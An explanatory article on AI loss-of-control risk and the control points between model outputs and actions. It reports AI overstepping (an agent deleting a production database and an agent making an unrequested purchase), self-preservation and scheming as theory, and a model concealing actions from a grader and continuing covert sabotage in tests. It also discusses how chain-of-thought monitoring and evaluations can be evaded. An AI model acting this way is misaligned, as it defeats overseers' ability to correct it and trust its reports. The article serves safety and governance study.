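# Control points between an AI system's outputs and real-world actions in loss-of-control risk

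## What loss of control means, and how an output becomes an action

In AI safety and policy, *loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Lawmakers took it up much later. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can serve many different tasks) lists it as a systemic risk.

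An AI model by itself produces only *output*, meaning text, code, or a structured request to another program. Output does nothing until someone or something carries it out, such as a program that holds a password, a machine, an institution such as a bank, or a person who follows a recommendation. The resulting change in the world outside the model is an *action*. *Control points* are places between an output and its lasting effects where a person or a mechanism can block, change, delay, stop or reverse the action. Much research on loss of control concerns an earlier stage, the model's own capabilities, goals and reasoning. People who start from the control points often recommend different precautions, partly because the two groups define loss of control differently.

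### Three definitions

No definition has won general acceptance, as Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a proposal for handling such emergencies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a scenario as loss of control only if at least one general-purpose AI system is acting beyond the control of any person or group, and people could restore control only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies accident analysis from safety engineering to AI, quotes that phrase beside the EU wording. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the older phrase left unclear whether it covered a system that people could still subdue, but only at enormous cost. The new wording includes that case. The 2026 report concentrates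 on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. It sets aside *passive* loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control.

The EU definition requires much less. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as risks from people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not mention recovery. An appendix includes harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, but only as a contributing characteristic that a systemic risk may or may not have. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, the chapter addresses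 providers of models, not of AI systems, but these providers should consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software into which others may build the model. That software matters here because it turns the model's outputs into actions.

A third formulation comes from RAND, a policy research institute. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

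Stix and colleagues use a real accident to show how far the international report and the EU code differ on reversibility. An AI coding system deleted a company's production database even though its user had told it to change nothing. On a literal reading of the EU code, this was a loss of control because the user could no longer reliably direct the system. It was not one under the international report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

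The difference between control and oversight is subtler, and partly one of emphasis. Control is the ability to change what a system does, while oversight is the arrangement by which people watch it and respond. Suppose an agent does serious damage over a weekend while nobody is watching, and an engineer easily switches it off on Monday morning. Oversight failed to constrain the agent, so RAND's definition could apply if the damage was grave enough, but the international report's would not. The reverse can also happen, when an operator watches every step of a process but has no way to stop it.

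Other papers try to identify what these definitions leave out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from public information, quotes a formulation by the Institute for Security and Technology that includes being unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state". Under this formulation, control includes undoing what a system does, as well as preventing and limiting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says most writers never explain what control is, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss. If that is right, looking only for systems that seek power would miss some cases. For example, an agent that disables the instruments operators use to run a power grid has taken control away from them, even if it cannot run the grid itself.

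### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues propose a scale to address this confusion. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. They placed these on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more and by halting any process it has already started. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

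The result is three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. *Strict loss of control* covers the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about 1.4 billion dollars of damage. This figure is the 1 billion dollar threshold at which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event in 2011, adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were classed as bounded and the other four, all about extinction, as strict.

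From this they conclude that deviation is not really loss of control. That excludes the deleted database, as well as a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Their legal argument is fairly strong, because the EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. Their argument from the literature is weaker. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about 30 billion dollars, but small accidents may be missing from the sample only because people prefer to write scenarios about catastrophes. They also allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

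The two axes, severity and persistence, are also less independent than they look. Lacking separate data, the paper used the same dollar estimate for both. A disaster that ends within an hour and one that nobody can halt for a year therefore land on the same point if they cost the same. The paper acknowledges the difficulty and calls the graph experimental, but the limitation matters for control points because a good way of stopping a system would change its persistence score.

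Gruetzemacher uses the international report's definition and sorts the costly but recoverable cases by cause. For adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it, he recommends planned escalation. For accidental cases, such as many agents interacting faster than anyone can supervise, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

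### An invoice for 4,000 euros

The path from output to action is easiest to follow in a small case, such as the invented one below. A mistake in this case would be a deviation at most, but larger actions pass through similar stages.

A company handles its suppliers' invoices with an *agent*, an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. An invoice for 4,000 euros arrives, and a manager tells the agent to pay it.

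The model begins by writing text. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before the answer or the action. Here it might write that the invoice matches a purchase order and falls due on Friday. The model's developer can read this text, and so can the company if the developer makes it available, and either could halt the agent before any money moves. The text gives reasons for the payment, but it does not show whether the invoice is genuine, and readers cannot be certain that those reasons produced the request that follows.

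That request is a *tool call*, a structured message requesting an action from a program. It specifies the payment program, payee, account number, amount, currency and date. It is still output, and a person or screening program that reads it can see exactly what would happen but very little about why. Some errors only become visible at this stage. For example, if the invoice gave the amount as "4.000", with a point as the thousands separator, the amount in the tool call may be four euros instead of four thousand.

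The *harness* is the software around the model that reads its tool calls and carries them out. The engineers who build it decide which tools the agent has, and an agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone. They can also make the harness pause or end the session. The harness has access to more of the history than any later stage because it can record the manager's instruction, the invoice, the model's text and every earlier tool call.

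Before the payment runs, the company may require it to pass a *gate*, a check outside the model. Suppose the finance department's rule allows payments below 5,000 euros to suppliers on an approved list and holds all others for an officer. The gate can compare the tool call with the company's records, including whether the company has already paid the invoice. An officer reviewing a payment sees whatever the approval screen displays, perhaps a name, an amount and a copy of the invoice. In this case the amount is below the limit, and no person reviews the payment.

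The bank will act only on an order that comes with a valid *credential*, which is a key, token or password that makes another system accept an action. The connection to the bank is one of the agent's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A *permission* sets what the agent is authorised to do with an affordance. The credential may not match the permission. If company policy lets the agent spend up to 5,000 euros at a time but the key works for transfers of any size, only the gate enforces the policy. An administrator can issue a narrower key or withdraw the existing one (*revocation*). The administrator sees a log of which key opened which system and when, but usually not the invoice behind the transfer.

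Next the order reaches the bank's system, which can check the balance, the customer's usual pattern of payments, lists of sanctioned parties and reports of fraud. A bank employee can hold the payment and call the company. But the order arrives properly authenticated as the customer's, and the bank usually cannot see the manager's instruction or the model's text. It may not know that an AI system was involved.

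At *settlement*, the banks move the money to the supplier's account. An instant transfer takes seconds, but an ordinary one can take until the next working day, which gives the company a chance to cancel. Staff who run the payment system see the account numbers and amount among those of many other payments.

After settlement, the company can only request a *recall*, in which its bank asks the recipient's bank for the money back. The recipient may have to agree. By this point the company may know far more than it did at the start, because the real supplier has complained or the monthly accounts do not balance, but it has far less power to act. If the recipient has spent the money or moved it on, the recall may recover nothing.

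No one along this path has all the relevant information. The company knows why it wanted to pay, and the bank may know that other customers have reported the account for fraud, but neither fact is sent with the order unless someone has arranged for it to be.

### Output, decision and action

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. They present these terms as their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy, but the terms fit the invoice example well. The tool call is the output. The decision comes when a rule, a person or the harness's default setting determines that the call will run. The action is the debit from the company's account.

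Any of these can occur without the next. The rule may block a tool call, which leaves an output and no payment. The finance officer may approve a payment that the bank rejects because the key has expired. If the bank's confirmation is lost and the harness resends the order, one decision can produce two payments. If the officer approves "4,000 euros to the printer" but the account number in the order belongs to somebody else, the resulting payment differs from the one the officer decided on.

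Some harnesses run every tool call as soon as the model produces it. This is sensible for harmless steps, such as opening a file, where the burden of checking would outweigh the benefit. Payments are riskier. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from action control, which applies at the moment of action. Without action control, the company in the invoice example has in effect approved in advance every payment the key allows. It has also lost the chance for a person to ask whether the model's text is a draft, a guess, a quotation from a supplier's email or an instruction. The harness carries out a guess in the same way as an instruction, provided the model has put it in the right format.

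Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect. Without a separate decision, this record is also incomplete. An auditor can find out what the model wrote and what the bank did, but not who, if anyone, judged that this payment should go ahead.

### Five places to intervene

Precautions against a bad payment, or something much worse, can be applied at five points: the system's reasoning, what it can access, each individual action, the party that receives the action, and the means of stopping or reversing it.

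The earliest control point is the system's reasoning, which developers can try to shape in training and inspect in use. People who think the danger lies in how the system reasons would put most of the effort here, because they expect a system with bad aims to look for another route when a check blocks one payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Work on reasoning mainly addresses the propensity.

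Some researchers, including Stix and colleagues, focus on the deployment environment because they hold that risk depends on what the system can reach and is allowed to do. Stix and colleagues' framework covers deployment context, affordances and permissions. These researchers would ask whether an invoice agent needs a connection to the bank at all, and would give it only the permissions it needs to do its job.

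Others accept that a useful agent will be able to take some dangerous actions, and want each consequential action checked before it runs, as the finance department's rule requires for payments above its limit. A related position is that whoever carries out the action, here the bank, should check it. This is attractive because the bank did not build the agent and can refuse an order without relying on the agent's harness.

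The remaining control point comes after the action has begun, when people can revoke the key, cancel the order before settlement or recall the money. One view holds that control means noticing, stopping and reversing bad actions in time. On this view, some bad actions will get through any check, so what matters is how quickly people find them and how much they can undo. This view is closest to the international report's definition, which defines loss of control by how hard control is to regain.

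## The view that the danger lies in how the system reasons

Suppose the invoice agent came out of training with a goal that nobody intended and enough skill to plan around the people who supervise it. It pays the 4,000 euros correctly, because a wrong payment might lead the company to switch it off or the developer to retrain it. It pays the next thousand invoices correctly too. The gate has nothing to block, and neither the bank nor anyone reading the logs sees anything unusual. People who locate the danger in the system's reasoning would say that the company had lost control of this agent before the first payment. The agent has not yet met a situation where it would gain more by acting on its real goal than by hiding it.

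The same people doubt that checks on actions can hold for long. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) predicted that an intelligent system would treat software barriers to modifying itself as problems to solve. A limit on payments is a similar barrier.

### From a goal to a hidden aim

The argument assumes that advanced AI systems will pursue goals consistently. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because once off it would play no more games. It will resist changes to its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess. It will also try to acquire computers, energy and space, because it could use them to play more or better. The paper calls such tendencies, which don't require malice, "drives",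 meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro based the premise on a theorem from economics. An agent whose preferences do not fit one consistent ranking can lose resources and gain nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory.

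Not everyone accepts the premise that AI systems will be goal-directed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, the most detailed study of how an AI system might hide its aims, assumes goal-directedness but warns that the assumption is not innocuous. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports measurements that count against it. The paper divides a model's errors into *bias*, which recurs from one attempt to the next, and *variance*, which changes between attempts. An invoice agent that always pays the same wrong account shows bias, while one that pays a different wrong account each time shows variance. On every task and frontier model in the study, the share of error due to variance grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several settings it was also higher in larger models than in smaller ones. The paper concludes that AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents,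 but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, the method analyses errors, and a system that was successfully hiding its aim might make very few.

Another premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. If the thesis is right, a system's intelligence does not guarantee that it will work out which goals are worth having. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not show that training will actually produce bad goals.

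As evidence, proponents point to experiments in which training rewarded the wrong thing or taught the wrong lesson. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it can recognise those reasons, but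 is much weaker evidence of what it would do. A system with a hidden aim would give the same answer, and Thorstad observes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, generalises the chess robot example. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better if it continues to exist, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. He added that agents may not bother to collect resources they cannot easily turn into something useful, and that the prediction is less straightforward when an agent has rivals of similar strength. But he warned that a system that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would turn on people once it expected to do better without them.

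Critics attack this step most directly. Thorstad argues that the word "convergence" blurs three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems will lack comparable restraint. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses formal methods and reaches a more moderate conclusion. He finds some truth in the convergence claim, but notes that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power unless we know what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of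 near-absolute power, so it predicts rather little about an agent that pays invoices.

Thorstad's objection is strongest against what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control. Bounded loss of control, which people can still contain, requires a weaker premise, because an agent could cause it by resisting correction for a few weeks without seeking to rule anyone.

Carlsmith explained why such an agent might pass every test. An AI system *schemes*, in his sense, if it performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. He names three conditions. The system must have *situational awareness*, meaning that it understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to do well, because an agent that cares only about today's invoice has no reason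 to seek power for later. And it must believe that performing well now will help it get the power to pursue its goal later.

His main reason for concern is that many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. If good performance is a route to power, a great many long-range goals would motivate a system to perform well, whereas the honest goals that produce equally good performance are much more specific. Training that rewards performance may therefore produce a schemer, and the developer would see only good results.

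Carlsmith also gives reasons why scheming might not happen. In the most common story, the system behaves well so that training will leave its goals alone, but training keeps adjusting the system and may change them anyway. Waiting to act on those goals is also worthwhile only if it later brings enough power to advance them. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which could lower performance. Before a system understands its situation, training also penalises any goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. He gave a gut estimate of about 25 percent for the probability of scheming. The estimate applies only to a model that is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human-level, and that was trained with the standard methods of the time on long, varied, real-world tasks, so it is not an estimate of the probability of disaster.

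### What developers would do

If the argument is right, the most valuable precautions come before deployment, when developers would try to train better goals. Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks, which gives a system less reason to care about the distant future. He also suggests searching harder for bad goals and penalising them before the system knows enough about its situation to hide them.

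They would then try to find out what the training had produced by reading the model's chain of thought and inspecting its internal states. Inspecting internal states is the aim of *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Finally, they would test for deception by giving the system apparent opportunities to misbehave. Carlsmith wants real opportunities to be hard to distinguish from traps, so that a schemer must spend effort telling them apart and risks exposure if it guesses wrong.

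A company can learn from all of this whether the agent would still behave well if the payment gate were gone, which it cannot learn from the gate itself. But only the developer can do most of this work, because a company that rents the model can rarely retrain it or look inside it.

### Two frameworks

Recent frameworks for monitoring loss of control build on these ideas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats and lists seven indicators.

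| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or situations, including the system's operators |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in people |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond authorised limits |
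| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over successive deployments |

Warning levels run from 0, where there are no indicators, to 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 4 requires widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real deployments, which would put the world at level 2 or above.

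The scale fits awkwardly with the theory behind it, because a level rises when someone observes an indicator, and the most worrying system in Carlsmith's account would show none. The indicators are better suited to systems that scheme badly or misbehave without a plan.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure the danger in advance. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to carry it out, and weak control. Their three factors are *misaligned motive*, *harm-enabling capability* and *monitoring evasion*. They divide these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, skill at cyberattacks, and deception, and measure them with 29 sets of tests.

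The three factor scores are then multiplied:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the scores are multiplied, a low score on any factor greatly reduces the result. With invented numbers, a model that scores 0.9 on motive, 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on evasion gets 0.081 overall. A model that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.125, so it ranks as more dangerous even though its goals are better.

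To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 longer cases in contained simulations. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a separate AI monitor, reading the record afterwards, missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. It fell to 0.57 when each point was one model in one scenario, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation at that level. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason at length were more capable than versions that do not, and scored worse on motive.

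These results suggest that something other than raw capability matters, as the view predicts. They do not show that the score predicts real loss of control. Thirteen models is a small sample, and the team built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so the short and long tests share a design. The score is also compatible with remedies outside the system. Huang and colleagues used further training to improve motives, but external monitoring to deal with evasion.

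### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's reasoning would be the most direct way to catch a bad aim before it becomes an action. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), some forty researchers from leading AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere explain why this can work.

One reason is *necessity*. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes information through a stack of layers each time it produces a piece of text. Information can move up the stack, but it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has already written. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last must therefore go through the text, much as a person who can do only short sums in their head needs paper for a long one. If the most serious harms require long planning, some of that planning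 should appear in writing. The other reason is *propensity*. Models often write out their reasoning even when they do not need to. In one example that Korbak and colleagues cite, a model explained, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which a company would want to read before the payment goes through.

Neither reason guarantees that the reader will see evidence of misbehaviour. On a hard task, the text must contain some of the information the model uses, but that evidence may be elsewhere, and the words may not carry their ordinary meaning. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Deleting a database can take a single command. Korbak and colleagues conclude that where a task does not require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but finding none is not strong evidence of safety.

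Korbak and colleagues also expect the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning to be fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, and new designs may allow models to reason at length without writing anything down. Rewarding a chain of thought for looking harmless may also produce one that looks harmless but no longer reflects how the model reached its decision. Training the reasoning and reading it, both of which this view recommends, can therefore conflict. Korbak and colleagues leave the conflict unresolved because training the reasoning might also make models substantially safer. They recommend that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if readability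 falls during training.

Measurement is at an early stage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures that another language model can apply. *Legibility* is roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether the text includes the reasoning the answer required. Neither would prove that a system is safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how this kind of monitoring could support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers would have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe with reasoning it does not write down, and either keep its written reasoning readable or train another model to translate it. According to the paper, anyone building a robust case of this kind would first need significant technical advances.

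### When a model suspects a test

Tests for deception have a related weakness. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, as Carlsmith's account would predict of a schemer. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) applies the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators to Anthropic's own documentation. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The share was much higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, including those about resisting shutdown. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions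 from the grader, but its written reasoning showed none of this. Inspecting internal states looks more useful here than reading the chain of thought, and Anthropic's interpretability tools detected features related to concealment during some of the model's misbehaviour.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the same model did not begin sabotage of its own accord when given ordinary research tasks. When testers started it partway through a task in which the earlier reasoning and actions already led towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and most of those attempts were covert. This is stronger evidence that the model can conceal sabotage than that it has a hidden goal, because the testers supplied the direction. The absence of sabotage on ordinary tasks is less reassuring if the model could tell that it was being tested.

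Verma and Tkeshelashvili's concern starts with how the system reasons, but most of the measures they propose do not act on its reasoning. They conclude that testing before release can no longer be the main means of control, and they would shift the emphasis to releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, and handling incidents as they occur.

### Nineteen studies of eight properties

The broadest challenge to the view is about its evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) identified eight properties that accounts of power-seeking AI treat as important, and selected 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 results to assess.

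Three of the researchers independently rated each result on whether the test measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the finding would hold in real use. For each question they chose "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a result speculative. Otherwise, the result counted as evidence for or against the property, weak if most ratings were "proceed with caution" and strong if most were "reasonable".

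No property reached the top grade. Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward), self-preservation and strategic deception were all graded "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep the copies running, was graded "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. Situational awareness was graded "weakly implausible", and the best-designed study in the review was among those that found evidence against it.

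That last finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view, because situational awareness is one of Carlsmith's conditions for scheming. It is also the least stable, since by the review's estimate stricter raters would call the property highly implausible and more generous ones weakly plausible. The Mythos Preview figures, from a newer model, point the other way, although noticing a test is only part of situational awareness. Strategic deception has firmer support. It rests on seven results and would remain weakly plausible even under strict rating, while the other five properties in its group would drop to speculative.

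The grades also don't show how much evidence supports each one. Goal misgeneralisation gets the same grade as strategic deception based on one study, in which the raters suspected the behaviour might be random or inconsistent. The review deals mainly with capabilities, because research on what systems are inclined to do is still sparse. It therefore gives the least coverage to the most important premise here, that training produces systems with wrong goals of their own.

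Defenders of the view have a good reply, much of it from Uuk and colleagues. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The grades are low mostly because the tests were artificial, and few of the studies looked for these properties without finding them. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the theory concerns more capable systems. A realistic test of the most dangerous properties may never be possible, since no responsible researcher would let a system try to copy itself across the open internet.

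But if the decisive tests are too dangerous to run, experiments can neither refute the theory nor do much to confirm it. The evidence Uuk and colleagues found was weak, even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. The case for the most extreme outcomes then depends largely on the premises that critics dispute, those about consistent goals and the pursuit of power.

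## The view that risk depends on what the system can reach and is allowed to do

Stix and colleagues start from practical decisions, such as whether a company should give an invoice agent access to its bank account. Companies have to make such decisions soon, but researchers may need years to settle whether AI systems develop hidden aims. Stix and colleagues separate a system's *intrinsic* factors, which are its capabilities and *propensities* (how it tends to behave in real use), from *extrinsic* factors: where people use it, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. They advise policymakers to act on the extrinsic factors now.

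They think a framework based on a system's capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but that nobody yet knows enough to build a usable one. They do not argue that these intrinsic factors matter less than access and permissions.

### Why capabilities do not yet give a rule

Researchers disagree about which capabilities and propensities could cause loss of control. The EU code and the 2025 edition of the international report both mention deception, autonomous replication, AI research, and a system's understanding of its own situation. The international report adds scheming, persuasion, skill at cyberattacks, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). The EU code adds power-seeking and resistance to goal changes, which Stix and colleagues regard as behaviours rather than capabilities.

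Researchers who agree that a capability is dangerous may still disagree about what it includes. For example, many accept that a system able to spread and adapt on its own would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether it would have to be able to copy itself. The categories also keep changing. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind grouped deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well to hide a different goal, with other risks of deception and persuasion, but in 2025 they treated it as a separate research area.

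Researchers also do not know how much of a capability is too much. In the company policies that Stix and colleagues compared, Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. Google DeepMind set one at the point where AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Both thresholds concern the pace of AI research, and a regulator could not use either to tell how close a system is to escaping control. Separate thresholds for each capability would also miss a danger that comes from combining two moderate capabilities.

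This is a good argument for not waiting, but some of the same gaps reappear on the extrinsic side. Stix and colleagues list among their open questions how to measure whether a deployment is high-stakes and which kinds of access various high-stakes uses strictly need. Under their checklist, deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) also consider what bad behaviour a given kind of access would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", which requires some view of those capabilities. The advantage of the extrinsic side is that people can act without the answer. For example, a company that doesn't know whether its agent would misuse the internet can withhold access to it.

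### Context, affordances and permissions

A *deployment context* is a particular use in a particular environment. A military might use one AI system to transcribe archived documents and another to help choose targets. The environment is the same, but only a failure of the targeting system is likely to kill people. Stix and colleagues call a context *high-stakes* if people can reasonably expect a malfunction there to do severe damage, and if complexity or lack of time makes the damage likely to spread before anyone can respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research.

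They recommend that deployers first decide whether a context is high-stakes and then trace how a failure could spread through connected systems, including those without AI. Sometimes the conclusion should be not to deploy at all. They would refuse to let an AI system directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

Within a given context, a system's affordances determine how much of its ability it can use. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials can allocate computing power to itself or widen its own access. An equally skilled agent without those accounts has no way to use that skill.

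Stix and colleagues use a social media site to show how permissions differ from affordances. A system may have technical access to the site, and so be able to read posts, but lack permission to publish. Or it may have permission to publish but no access, and the permission then has no effect until someone provides access. Publishing requires both, so a deployer can prevent it by withholding either. Withholding access is the sturdier restriction because it works by itself, whereas withholding permission works only if something enforces it, such as the gate or the narrower bank key in the invoice example.

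For each affordance, a deployer should ask whether the task needs it. If it does, the deployer should consider every action it would make possible, work out what could go wrong, and use permissions to rule out as much of this as feasible. Permissions should start from *least privilege*, a long-established rule of computer security that a program gets only the access it needs for its task. The deployer should also weigh what each permission adds against the oversight people lose. For example, a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. Deployers should allow for the possibility that a more advanced system will manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions. They should repeat this assessment at set intervals and whenever the risks change, such as when a more capable model replaces the old one.

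The instruction to consider every possible action is realistic for calendar access, but not for internet access or the ability to run code, which each allow more actions than anyone could list. The practical options for such broad affordances are to remove them or replace them with narrower ones.

Stix and colleagues restrict both access and permissions in their example of an assistant that manages an email inbox. They take away internet access because the assistant can answer emails without it. They also take away permission to delete emails, because archiving them clears the inbox just as well and lets the user recover them. The assistant can still see which hours are free on the calendar, but not what the appointments are. To stop it from attaching a confidential file, they suggest limiting it to one folder that only the user can fill, or having the user approve each email before it is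 sent.

### A log reader at a power company

The same method works for a more serious case, also invented. A power company wants an agent to read the overnight logs from its substations and send its engineers a summary of faults each morning. The project team proposes connecting the agent to everything that might be useful.

The log reader is used in critical infrastructure but only to summarise, so whether its context is high-stakes depends largely on its affordances. Stix and colleagues reviewed a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which American utilities hand control of the grid to AI systems that pursue the wrong target. The systems impose longer and longer blackouts to balance supply and demand, and some eventually block human intervention. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at roughly 2.3 trillion dollars, assuming that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the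 EU and the United States went unmet for three months. An agent that cannot operate any equipment could not cause such blackouts directly, so the company's first decision is to keep the log reader away from the control system.

| Proposed affordance | Decision | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Log server inside the control network | Replace with a copy outside that network | Read the past 30 days of logs, without editing or deleting |
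| Connection to the control system | Remove | None |
| Internet access | Remove | None |
| Ability to run code | Replace with a fixed search tool | Search the copied logs |
| Company email | Narrow to a single outgoing channel | Send one report a day to a fixed list of engineers |
| Maintenance ticket system | Keep | Draft tickets, which an engineer must submit |

These choices make the agent less useful. It cannot look up a manufacturer's warning about a transformer or alert anyone overnight. The company might decide that overnight alerts are worth the risk and allow them, with a limit on how many the agent may send.

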